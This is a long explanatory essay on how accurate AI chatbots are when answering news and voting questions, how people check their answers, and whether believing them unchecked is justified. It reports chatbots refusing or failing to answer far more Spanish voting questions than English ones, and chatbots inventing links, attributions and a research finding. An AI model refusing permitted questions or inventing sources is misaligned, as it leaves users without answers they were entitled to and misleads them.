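### What journalists found in whole answers

A study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC gives a much worse impression. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of them:

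- 31% had significant problems with sourcing, such as missing links or links that didn't support the claim.
- 20% had significant problems with accuracy.
- 14% left out context that a reader needed.

The chatbots produced these answers in late May and early June 2025, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now several generations old.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the others. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers overall would have had significant issues, and about 18% would have had significant issues with sourcing. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained an attribution, such as "according to Radio France", that journalists found to be wrong or couldn't verify. The EBU suspects that the opening request to use a broadcaster's material encouraged these attributions,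 so people who ask without it might see fewer of them.

Outdated information was one of the most common factual problems. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Questions about changing events, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, caused the most problems.

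The raters had a stake in the results, since they worked for organisations whose articles the chatbots were using, and the EBU was calling for regulation of AI companies. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and part of that variation may reflect how strictly they judged. But the many published examples of errors, such as naming the wrong pope, don't depend on a rater's opinion.

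The chatbots had improved since the BBC ran a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% then to 37% in 2025. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No newer round seems to have replaced the 2025 figures, which Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted in July 2026.

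### Why the two studies differ so much

The chatbots in the Stanford test were wrong 12% of the time on average, yet nearly half the answers in the EBU study had a significant issue. Newer models explain some of the difference. Gemini ranked last in the EBU study and first in Stanford's, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

The larger reason is that the studies counted different things. In the Stanford test, a chatbot passed if it chose the right letter, whatever else it wrote and whichever pages it cited. In the EBU study, an answer could fail because of one faulty claim, quotation or link, or because it left something out. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of getting each claim right and its errors are independent, the chance that an answer with ten claims is entirely right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. About 40% of such answers would contain at least one error.

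The failure rate for the same set of answers can depend heavily on the standard used to judge them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. When the study also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

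The order of the Stanford and EBU results reverses when only accuracy is counted. About 30% of the Stanford answers were wrong when the questions came without answer options, while 20% of the EBU answers had significant accuracy problems. The Stanford questions were about obscure details, whereas some of the EBU questions were as easy as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Neither study supports a single error rate for chatbots answering questions about the news.

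### Voting rules in the autumn of 2026

Web search should work well for questions about voting, because American states publish the rules on official websites. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. Its report, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), covers more than 150,000 answers. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

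In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four services had an average error rate of about 7%, assuming each service supplied the same number of answers.

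For Spanish questions about voting, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Innovating for the Public Good published these interim figures on 26 October. It expected the final data, collected up to Election Day, to include more than 300,000 answers, so the rates may have changed.

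*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a separate test that supports the general finding. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for a guide to the races at an address in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't give the congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one and therefore listed candidates the voter couldn't vote for. Only about 41% of all the guides named the right district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors only because they usually named no district.

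Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of its assistant Alexa's errors and had paused making voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned partnerships with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies official voting information. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data.

A chatbot may not direct people to an official source even when one is available. States United's *AI and Elections*, an American study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found incomplete and inconsistent answers even as accuracy improved. States United said when it announced the study that the two services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

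### Three faults in a citation

A citation can fail in three ways: the link may not lead to a page, the page may not support the claim, or the page may support the claim but be unreliable. In the first two cases, the reader can't trace the claim to a source.

| Fault | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Copilot gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that didn't exist | Open the link |
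| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | ChatGPT named Francis as pope and linked to a Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle | Read the page |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, copying a mistake from the website it cited | Compare it with a better source |

Links to missing pages are the easiest fault to prevent. If the chatbot's software copies addresses from its search results, every link should at least lead to a page that existed when the search engine found it. But if the model writes the address itself, token by token, it can invent a plausible address just as it can invent a plausible birthday. Invented references in court filings and research papers are the same kind of error. Invented links can also harm the supposed source. NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted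 articles on controversial subjects without explanation.

A cited source may support only part of an answer. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. A reader who checked the source would find both numbers, but scientists had studied only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and the 25 were among those 29. The answer therefore implied a share of 11%, when the correct figure was 86% of the events studied. Quotations have similar problems. In the EBU study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly had significant faults in the quotation.

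An unreliable source is harder to notice, because opening the link seems to confirm the answer. The website behind the Georgia error, myvotega.com, labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner told the Post that it was "a small beta site" and that he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it. He has since corrected the district. Satire causes the same problem, and so does old news, even from a reliable publisher. Copilot's answer to the BBC was that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006, 19 years earlier.

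An answer can be wrong even when its citation has none of these faults. The page about merchant sailors existed, gave the figure of 10–12%, and may have been accurate for the period and group of sailors it covered. A reader would have had to find the Hindi article that the chatbot's search missed to learn that the BBC had reported 7%.

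## How people check an answer, and when they stop

Checking an answer means comparing it with something that doesn't share the answer's cause of error. If a chatbot invents someone's birthday, the civil register is a good check, because the registrar wrote the entry without consulting the chatbot. If the chatbot copied a wrong birthday from a website, opening that website isn't a check, even though the date there will match. (Broken or irrelevant links at least show up when a reader opens them.)

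Whether a comparison can reveal an error depends on what caused the error, which the reader usually doesn't know. Asking the same chatbot twice can expose a random guess but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A second website is a useful check on someone's birth date if its author saw the birth certificate, but not if the author copied the first website. The safest choice is a source whose author had independent access to the fact.

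### Proof, observation and records

Some claims can be checked without consulting any source. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

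Claude, a language model, may have proposed false steps while working on the proof, but they don't affect the result because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to trust Claude. On a much smaller scale, anyone can check a chatbot's arithmetic with a calculator.

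People can check other claims by observation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a shop is open can walk there, and someone who asks how to reset a router can try the instructions.

Most historical and biographical facts can't be confirmed by calculation or direct observation. No calculation gives Richard Feynman's date of birth, and nobody can now observe the event. Even Feynman knew the date only from relatives and documents. Calculation can sometimes show that a claim is false. For example, a biography that says Feynman was born on Sunday 11 May 1918 must contain a mistake, because that day was a Saturday. But calculation can't show that 11 May is the right date, because 18 May was a Saturday too. To confirm the date, a reader still needs a record, even if the chatbot was meant to replace it.

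### How often people open the sources

The most detailed evidence on everyday behavior comes from 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary. Nearly all the summaries cited sources, and 88% cited at least three. People clicked on a cited source in just 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

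Google tends to show summaries for longer searches and for questions, which might explain the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) accounted for the wording of each search and each person's habits, and the differences remained. Summaries were associated with a smaller increase in ended sessions when the search began with a question word. The study did not assign summaries at random, so it is still uncertain whether they caused people to stop.

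The 1% click rate doesn't show how often people check answers. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see what the pages contained, so some people may have seen a different summary in March. They also counted only the first three cited links. Someone who went straight to a website they already trusted would have checked the answer without clicking on any link, and many searches are too unimportant to check. But some people who did click probably just wanted to read more.

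People report clicking much more often than this. Of people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The figure ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. In the international survey reported in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week.

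The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* covers the same survey under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". Its figure is 4%, but this is a share of all respondents, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots. This is consistent with the 42% figure, since 42% of the 10% who do get news from chatbots is about 4% of all respondents. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% say they do it to verify facts.

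In a British survey by the research company Ipsos, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Ipsos asked people about their habits, whereas the Pew researchers recorded individual visits, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But people probably overestimate how often they check.

How much people say they trust an answer doesn't reliably predict whether they check it. Press Gazette reports that 20% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In the United Kingdom, 6% trusted AI answers. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that, in the same survey, 32% trusted news found through search engines and 22% trusted news on social media.

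Chatbot users check less of what they read than the widespread distrust of chatbots would suggest. This may be partly because many of the distrustful respondents don't use chatbots for news. A user can also believe that chatbots are often wrong and still accept a particular answer because it sounds right.

### What makes people check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were deliberately wrong. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

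Some participants checked every time because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. The decision depended mostly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. This is a bad way to decide, because some people check answers that are obviously fine and others accept answers that look doubtful. However, participants earned only £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend several minutes researching one.

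In the same experiment, people who used a chatbot with a warm style agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used a neutral one.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They had 477 people test what they said was a new health assistant. It gave people false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

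Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw only an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a second could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click the button before continuing, and a fourth had none of these. The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust, but people who clicked the button became more sceptical. When the check was optional, nearly half of the participants used it.

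That is a far higher share than the 1% who clicked on a source in Google's summaries. The experiment was about health, and people who know they are testing a product may be more careful than usual. But the check also took only one click, and the system did the comparison for them, whereas someone who opens a cited page still has to find the relevant passage and read it. (People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, which would exaggerate the button's effect in the optional group.)

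Chatbots could also prompt people to check by expressing doubt. Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied this in 2024 with medical questions, and let participants search the web. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching reduced blind agreement with the AI, but people who had AI help checked less and were less accurate overall than people who had none. That comparison doesn't show whether doubtful wording works better than confident wording.

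In other experiments, chatbots saved people time without making them less accurate on average. Yazan and colleagues cite several:

- Si and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether claims were true. Those who had a chatbot's help were faster than those who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate.
- Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Bing's chatbot with its search engine on 24 tasks. People did equally well with both, but the chatbot took less time and fewer clicks.
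- Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT to choose among several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and did no worse.

Average accuracy can combine gains on some claims with losses on others. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people were less accurate when the chatbot's explanation was wrong, so they must have been more accurate on the other claims. If a newer chatbot is wrong less often, the gains will outweigh the losses, even if people are just as likely as before to believe a wrong explanation.

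### When a check is worth two minutes

People who don't check aren't necessarily careless. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and an undetected error costs the user 60 minutes. If a share $q$ of answers is wrong, a check saves $60q$ minutes on average. It is worth making when

$$60q > 2,$$

which means when more than about 3.3% of answers are wrong. At an error rate of 12%, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average and is clearly worthwhile. At 2%, it saves 1.2 minutes and costs 2, so the user does better to accept the answer.

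Here are the results for 1,000 claims:

| Error rate | What the user does | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Checks everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 12% | Checks nothing | 0 | 120 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 2% | Checks everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2% | Checks nothing | 0 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A sensible user of the less accurate chatbot checks everything and catches every error, while a sensible user of the better chatbot stops checking and misses 20 errors. The better chatbot still saves its user 800 minutes, but it leaves more false claims that the user may repeat to others.

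This result depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is that anyone checks every answer. If users of the less accurate chatbot check only half of its answers, 60 errors get through. They would have to check more than 83% to let through fewer than 20. The evidence suggests that most people check much less than that, so a more accurate chatbot should usually reduce the number of errors that get through.

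Checks may also miss errors. A 2-minute check that finds only half of the errors is worthwhile only when more than 6.7% of answers are wrong. Even a careful reader will miss a popular error if they check it against a website that repeats it.

The calculation also leaves out the harm to other people. Suppose the user loses 60 minutes to an error, and everyone who hears it from the user loses a combined 50 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, a check now saves 2.2 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. But the user gets back only 1.2 of those minutes, which is less than the check takes, and so has no selfish reason to check. A journalist or teacher who repeats a wrong date to thousands of people may do much more harm.

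Finally, the example treats all answers as equally risky, but error rates can depend on how hard the question is. Claude Fable 5.2's 12% error rate, for example, came from deliberately difficult questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims concern obscure facts and are wrong 15.5% of the time, while the other 900 are wrong 0.5% of the time. The overall error rate is still 2%. Someone who checks only the obscure claims spends 200 minutes and misses 4.5 errors on average, which add another 270 minutes. The total is 470 minutes, compared with 1,200 for checking nothing and 2,000 for checking everything.

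Selective checking works only if users can tell which answers are risky. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a research paper. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper studied poetry workshops about environmental change and didn't measure memory at all. The error came to light only because the paper was Illingworth's own. To anyone else, the precise figure would probably have made the summary look more reliable. Illingworth now asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes.

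Users also need some idea of the error rate, and they learn it mostly from the errors they notice. Someone who checks regularly will find out if a chatbot gets worse. Someone who has stopped checking notices only the mistakes that cause obvious trouble, and may go on believing that 2% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 12%. This supports the sceptic's claim that people who rely on a language model lose the means to notice its faults, though an occasional check on a random sample of answers would be enough to restore them. (Whether it can be reasonable to believe an answer without checking it is a separate question.)

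### Asking several models

Another cheap check is to put the same question to several chatbots. If five models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or less than 1%. If the five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader has gained nothing by asking more than one.

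Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose all five models fail together on 5% of questions, their other errors are unrelated, and each model is still right 90% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared failures. Asking a hundred more models that fail on those same questions would hardly help.

Models' errors coincide much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company,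 and also between accurate models from different companies.

Some of this agreement between models may be less worrying than it looks. People also choose tempting wrong options, and if the answer key contains a mistake, the models that agree with one another may be right. The tests also offered only a few wrong answers per question, so models were more likely to choose the same one by chance than if they had been asked for a birthday, which has 364 possible wrong answers.

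Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. Of 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer, every model was wrong on the same 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been right on those problems. A standard statistical model, based on the similarity between pairs of models, predicted only about 2.1%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

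In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge how the meanings of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Because the models made the same mistakes on the same items, the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. The models were judging language rather than recalling facts, so the figure of two may not apply to dates or names.

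For checking facts, a more accurate second model may be worth more than one from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

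The term $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that would occur if the errors were unrelated, and correlation adds the rest. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 open models and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, two models would both accept 4.2% of false claims if they are from the same family and 3.3% if they are from different families. Halving each model's error rate at the same correlation would reduce the same-family figure to 2.0%.

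The measured benefit of mixing model families was about as small. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixing families was slightly worse, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues also show that a reader can detect some shared errors without consulting a record. They asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so a reader who didn't know the facts couldn't distinguish their answers from correct ones.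 The same check would work for claims about which of two people is older, with the same limitation.

For facts such as birthdays, whether comparing models exposes an error depends largely on why the models are wrong. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that two Qwen models had a 70% overlap in the questions on which they hallucinated, and two DeepSeek models 66%. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. These figures measure how often models hallucinate on the same questions, not whether they give the same false answers. If two models don't know a birthday and both guess, they will almost certainly give different dates, just as three chatbots gave different titles for Kalai's dissertation, and the reader will see that something is wrong.

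Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search didn't. This may be because the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors themselves, so other AI systems had no particular reason to repeat them. A mistake that came from widely copied text would be harder to catch this way, because both models could have learned it.

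Web search can lead models with different training to make the same error. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district because a small website had done so. If another company's chatbot had repeated the district from that website, a voter comparing the two answers would have seen them agree, even though both came from one person's mistake.

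## What would justify believing an unchecked answer

People learn their date of birth from their parents and a certificate, and although hardly anyone checks it, we still say they know it. Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant countries also comes from others. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that nobody has the time, ability or means to master every subject. Everyone therefore depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. If failing to check a belief were enough to make it unjustified, beliefs taken from encyclopedias would be as unjustified as those taken from chatbots. An objection to believing chatbots therefore has to identify a difference between them and the sources people already trust.

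### Instruments, witnesses and institutions

It is reasonable to believe the reading of an instrument such as a thermometer, without thinking the instrument is honest, if somebody has tested it and the user stays within the tested conditions. The Communications of the ACM article calls these conditions a machine's safe operating range. Chip makers, for example, measure how a chip's error rate rises with its speed and warn customers not to run it too fast.

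People who report what they saw can lie or be mistaken. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view that a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said something. If the best explanation is that the speaker is sincere and competent on the matter, the hearer can believe them. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence this takes. If a friend who has always told the truth says that the main road is closed, nearly everyone would agree that believing the friend is justified. If a new neighbour says it, reductionists would want positive evidence that the neighbour is reliable, while anti-reductionists would accept the neighbour's word as long as nothing counted against it.

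Readers of a birth certificate rely on the civil register, an institution with rules for signing and correcting entries, because the clerk who issues the certificate probably knows nothing about the birth. Institutions also support trust in experts. Marchal and colleagues mention peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty.

A chatbot resembles all three, since it is a machine, it answers in sentences as a witness would, and a company runs it. A user who believes it because it sounds like a well-informed person is judging a machine as if it were a witness. But nobody has shown that the machine's fluency indicates accuracy on the subject in question.

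### Is a good track record enough?

According to reliabilism, a theory that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, take a similar view of AI. In their view, a system doesn't need to understand truth or have intentions, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. For a chatbot, the argument would be:

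- P1: A belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it.
- P2: Believing this chatbot's answers is a sufficiently reliable process.
- Conclusion: A user is justified in believing its answer without checking.

It is hard to decide which process to assess. When someone accepts a chatbot's answer about a little-known computer scientist's birthday, we could describe the process as accepting a chatbot's answers in general, its answers about birthdays, or its answers about little-known people. These may have very different success rates. Epistemologists call this difficulty the generality problem. It arises for every source, but it is especially serious for language models because their accuracy depends so much on the subject.

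Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a fever, and the clinic's thermometer shows a normal temperature for everyone. The thermometer is right 99% of the time, but it is useless for detecting fevers. Before taking a reading, a nurse could already be 99% sure that a patient had no fever, and the reading doesn't change that.

If the maker had stated that the thermometer works only below 38 °C, the nurse would have known not to rely on it. The Communications of the ACM article argues that researchers haven't been able to define such a range for language models. Accuracy figures for separate subjects would help, but how hard a question is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't count the Ds in its own name.

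Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly. It is right 99% of the time on well-documented matters, which make up nine tenths of the questions, and 59% of the time on the rest. A user who asks the usual mix and can't tell the two kinds apart should be about 95% confident in each answer. A local historian who asks only about obscure parish priests will get correct answers 59% of the time. The historian may suspect that these questions are harder than average, but can't tell from the overall figure how much harder. The overall figure therefore helps to predict how many of next month's answers will be wrong, but it justifies the same confidence in a particular answer only if the user has no reason to think the question is unusual.

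Trusting an almanac with scattered, unmarked errors is easier to justify. If 100 of its 10,000 birthdays are wrong, and every entry is equally likely to be wrong, a reader can be 99% confident in each. But a reader who copies 100 of them has only about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of getting an error-free list. The reader can reasonably believe each date on the list and also believe that at least one is probably wrong. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence in a book but apologise in the preface for any remaining mistakes. The almanac's errors also stay in the same place, so the publisher can list them once readers find them. A chatbot's errors tend to cluster in obscure subjects, and another user may not get the same ones.

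Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* that accuracy is not the same as trustworthiness, and that users should also be able to trace the reasons for an answer or see how uncertain it is. They warn that greater accuracy can do harm, because people may stop questioning a chatbot that usually seems right. But people already check so few answers that the gain in accuracy would probably outweigh this loss of vigilance.

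### Does somebody have to vouch for the answer?

Reliabilists can treat a statement like a reading on an instrument. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that believing a speaker differs from believing a statement on the evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, asks how one person's entitlement to believe something could pass to another who has no idea what it rests on. The answer in *Telling as inviting to trust* is that speakers can give reasons by inviting trust as well as by supplying evidence. Philosophers call such positions assurance views. Neither Moran nor Hinchman was writing about chatbots, but their reasoning extends to them in the last two steps below:

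1. A speaker who tells somebody something takes responsibility for its truth and invites the hearer to trust them.
2. This gives the hearer a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence.
3. A language model can't take responsibility for anything.
4. A chatbot's answer therefore can't give a user this kind of reason.

A woman's wet umbrella is evidence that it has been raining, but she hasn't assured anyone that it has. If she tells a friend that it has been raining and it hasn't, the friend can hold her to account.

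The conclusion rules out only one kind of reason for believing a chatbot. It leaves ordinary evidence, such as a good record on similar questions, which is also a reason to believe a thermometer's readings. DuVall similarly concludes that language models can be credible experts under the right conditions, but not credible testifiers in the ordinary sense. On that view, a belief based only on a model's word would be unjustified, though the model might deserve trust as an expert system if somebody has established its competence.

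Assurance isn't sufficient for justification either. An honest witness with a poor memory might vouch for ten dates and get three wrong. Taking responsibility for the dates doesn't improve the witness's memory. A defender of the assurance view can reply that the witness does give a reason to believe the dates, but not a good enough one. That seems right, but it means that reliability matters too. Someone who only needs a correct date should use an almanac that is right 99% of the time rather than ask the witness.

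A witness who recalls ten dates and gets three wrong may still be useful if they know which memories are weak. If they say they are unsure of four dates, and those four include all three errors, the other six are correct. A chatbot that expressed doubt about the answers likely to be wrong would help in the same way, even if the doubt wasn't sincere.

Even if we treat the company as the speaker, it hasn't vouched for each answer. Companies usually warn users, honestly, that their chatbots can make mistakes.

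### The charge of indifference to truth

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces "bullshit", the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that shows no concern for whether it is true. Bullshitting differs from lying because a liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. They reason that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce convincing text. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth either way, even when its answer happens to be right.

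Fisher (2024) replies that something without intentions can't say anything in the usual sense, any more than wind in the trees says "shhh", so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. But Fisher thinks the charge of bullshitting contains an important point, and restates it without mentioning mental states. In this version, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, which is a problem developers can do something about.

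Fisher reports that in October 2023, ChatGPT described how John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond and came out soaked and smiling. In November, given the same prompt, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that the program had begun to check its answers. Two answers can't establish this, since a chatbot's answers also vary by chance, but they illustrate the difference a check would make.

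*Language Without Propositions* (2026) contrasts human bullshitters, who understand truth but disregard it, with language models, which have no concept of truth. On this account, hallucination will remain a problem until models represent whole propositions, which can be true or false, and not just relations between tokens.

People reasonably believe a thermometer, even though it has no concept of temperature, because its reading depends on the temperature. We can ask whether a chatbot's answer depends on the facts in the same way. A model names Paris as the capital of France because its training text does, and the text does because Paris is the capital. If the capital were Lyon, the text and the answer would probably be different. But if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model that guesses 3 July would have made the same guess whatever the true date was. The charge of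 indifference to truth fits this guess much better than the answer about Paris.

The claim about design is also too simple for current systems, because developers now train models partly for factual accuracy. Marchal and colleagues call this pursuit of accuracy instrumental, because a model may check that a citation exists only because training rewarded it for doing so. But the citation still gets checked, whatever the reason. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also rejects the Glasgow philosophers' argument, arguing that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

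### An answer that nobody has judged

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make an objection that would apply even to a chatbot that was always right:

1. People form judgements by perceiving the world, drawing on experience, reasoning about causes and noticing their own uncertainty. They also have goals and values, and their mistakes have consequences for them.
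2. Language models do none of this. They produce likely continuations of text.
3. People treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, as jurors did in a mock trial when they found confident witnesses more credible.
4. Users therefore feel that they know something, although plausibility has taken the place of judgement.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this condition "Epistemia". They stress that it doesn't depend on error rates, so a reliabilist can't answer them just by pointing to better test scores.

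They go too far in claiming that language models have no internal signs of uncertainty and can't withhold an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found signals inside models that help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and some current models decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

A reader who looks up a birthday in an almanac also gets an answer without weighing any evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that an editor weighed it beforehand, but nobody did so for the chatbot's answer. This is a real difference when a chatbot answers from memory. When it retrieves a date from an encyclopedia, an editor has checked the date, but nobody has checked whether the chatbot chose the right article and read it correctly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that retrieval can reduce errors but warn that it can make answers more persuasive without making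 anyone responsible for them.

Their objection also matters more for some questions than for others. A reader loses little by not forming an independent judgement about a birthday, because there is hardly anything to weigh. But a reader who accepts a ready-made answer on whether a politician is a dictator misses the arguments, and may not realise that informed people disagree.

### Newspapers and experts make mistakes too

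Defenders of chatbots can reply that critics apply a double standard. Newspapers print errors without marking them, and doctors give wrong advice confidently. If an unmarked error disqualified a source, people could believe almost no sources.

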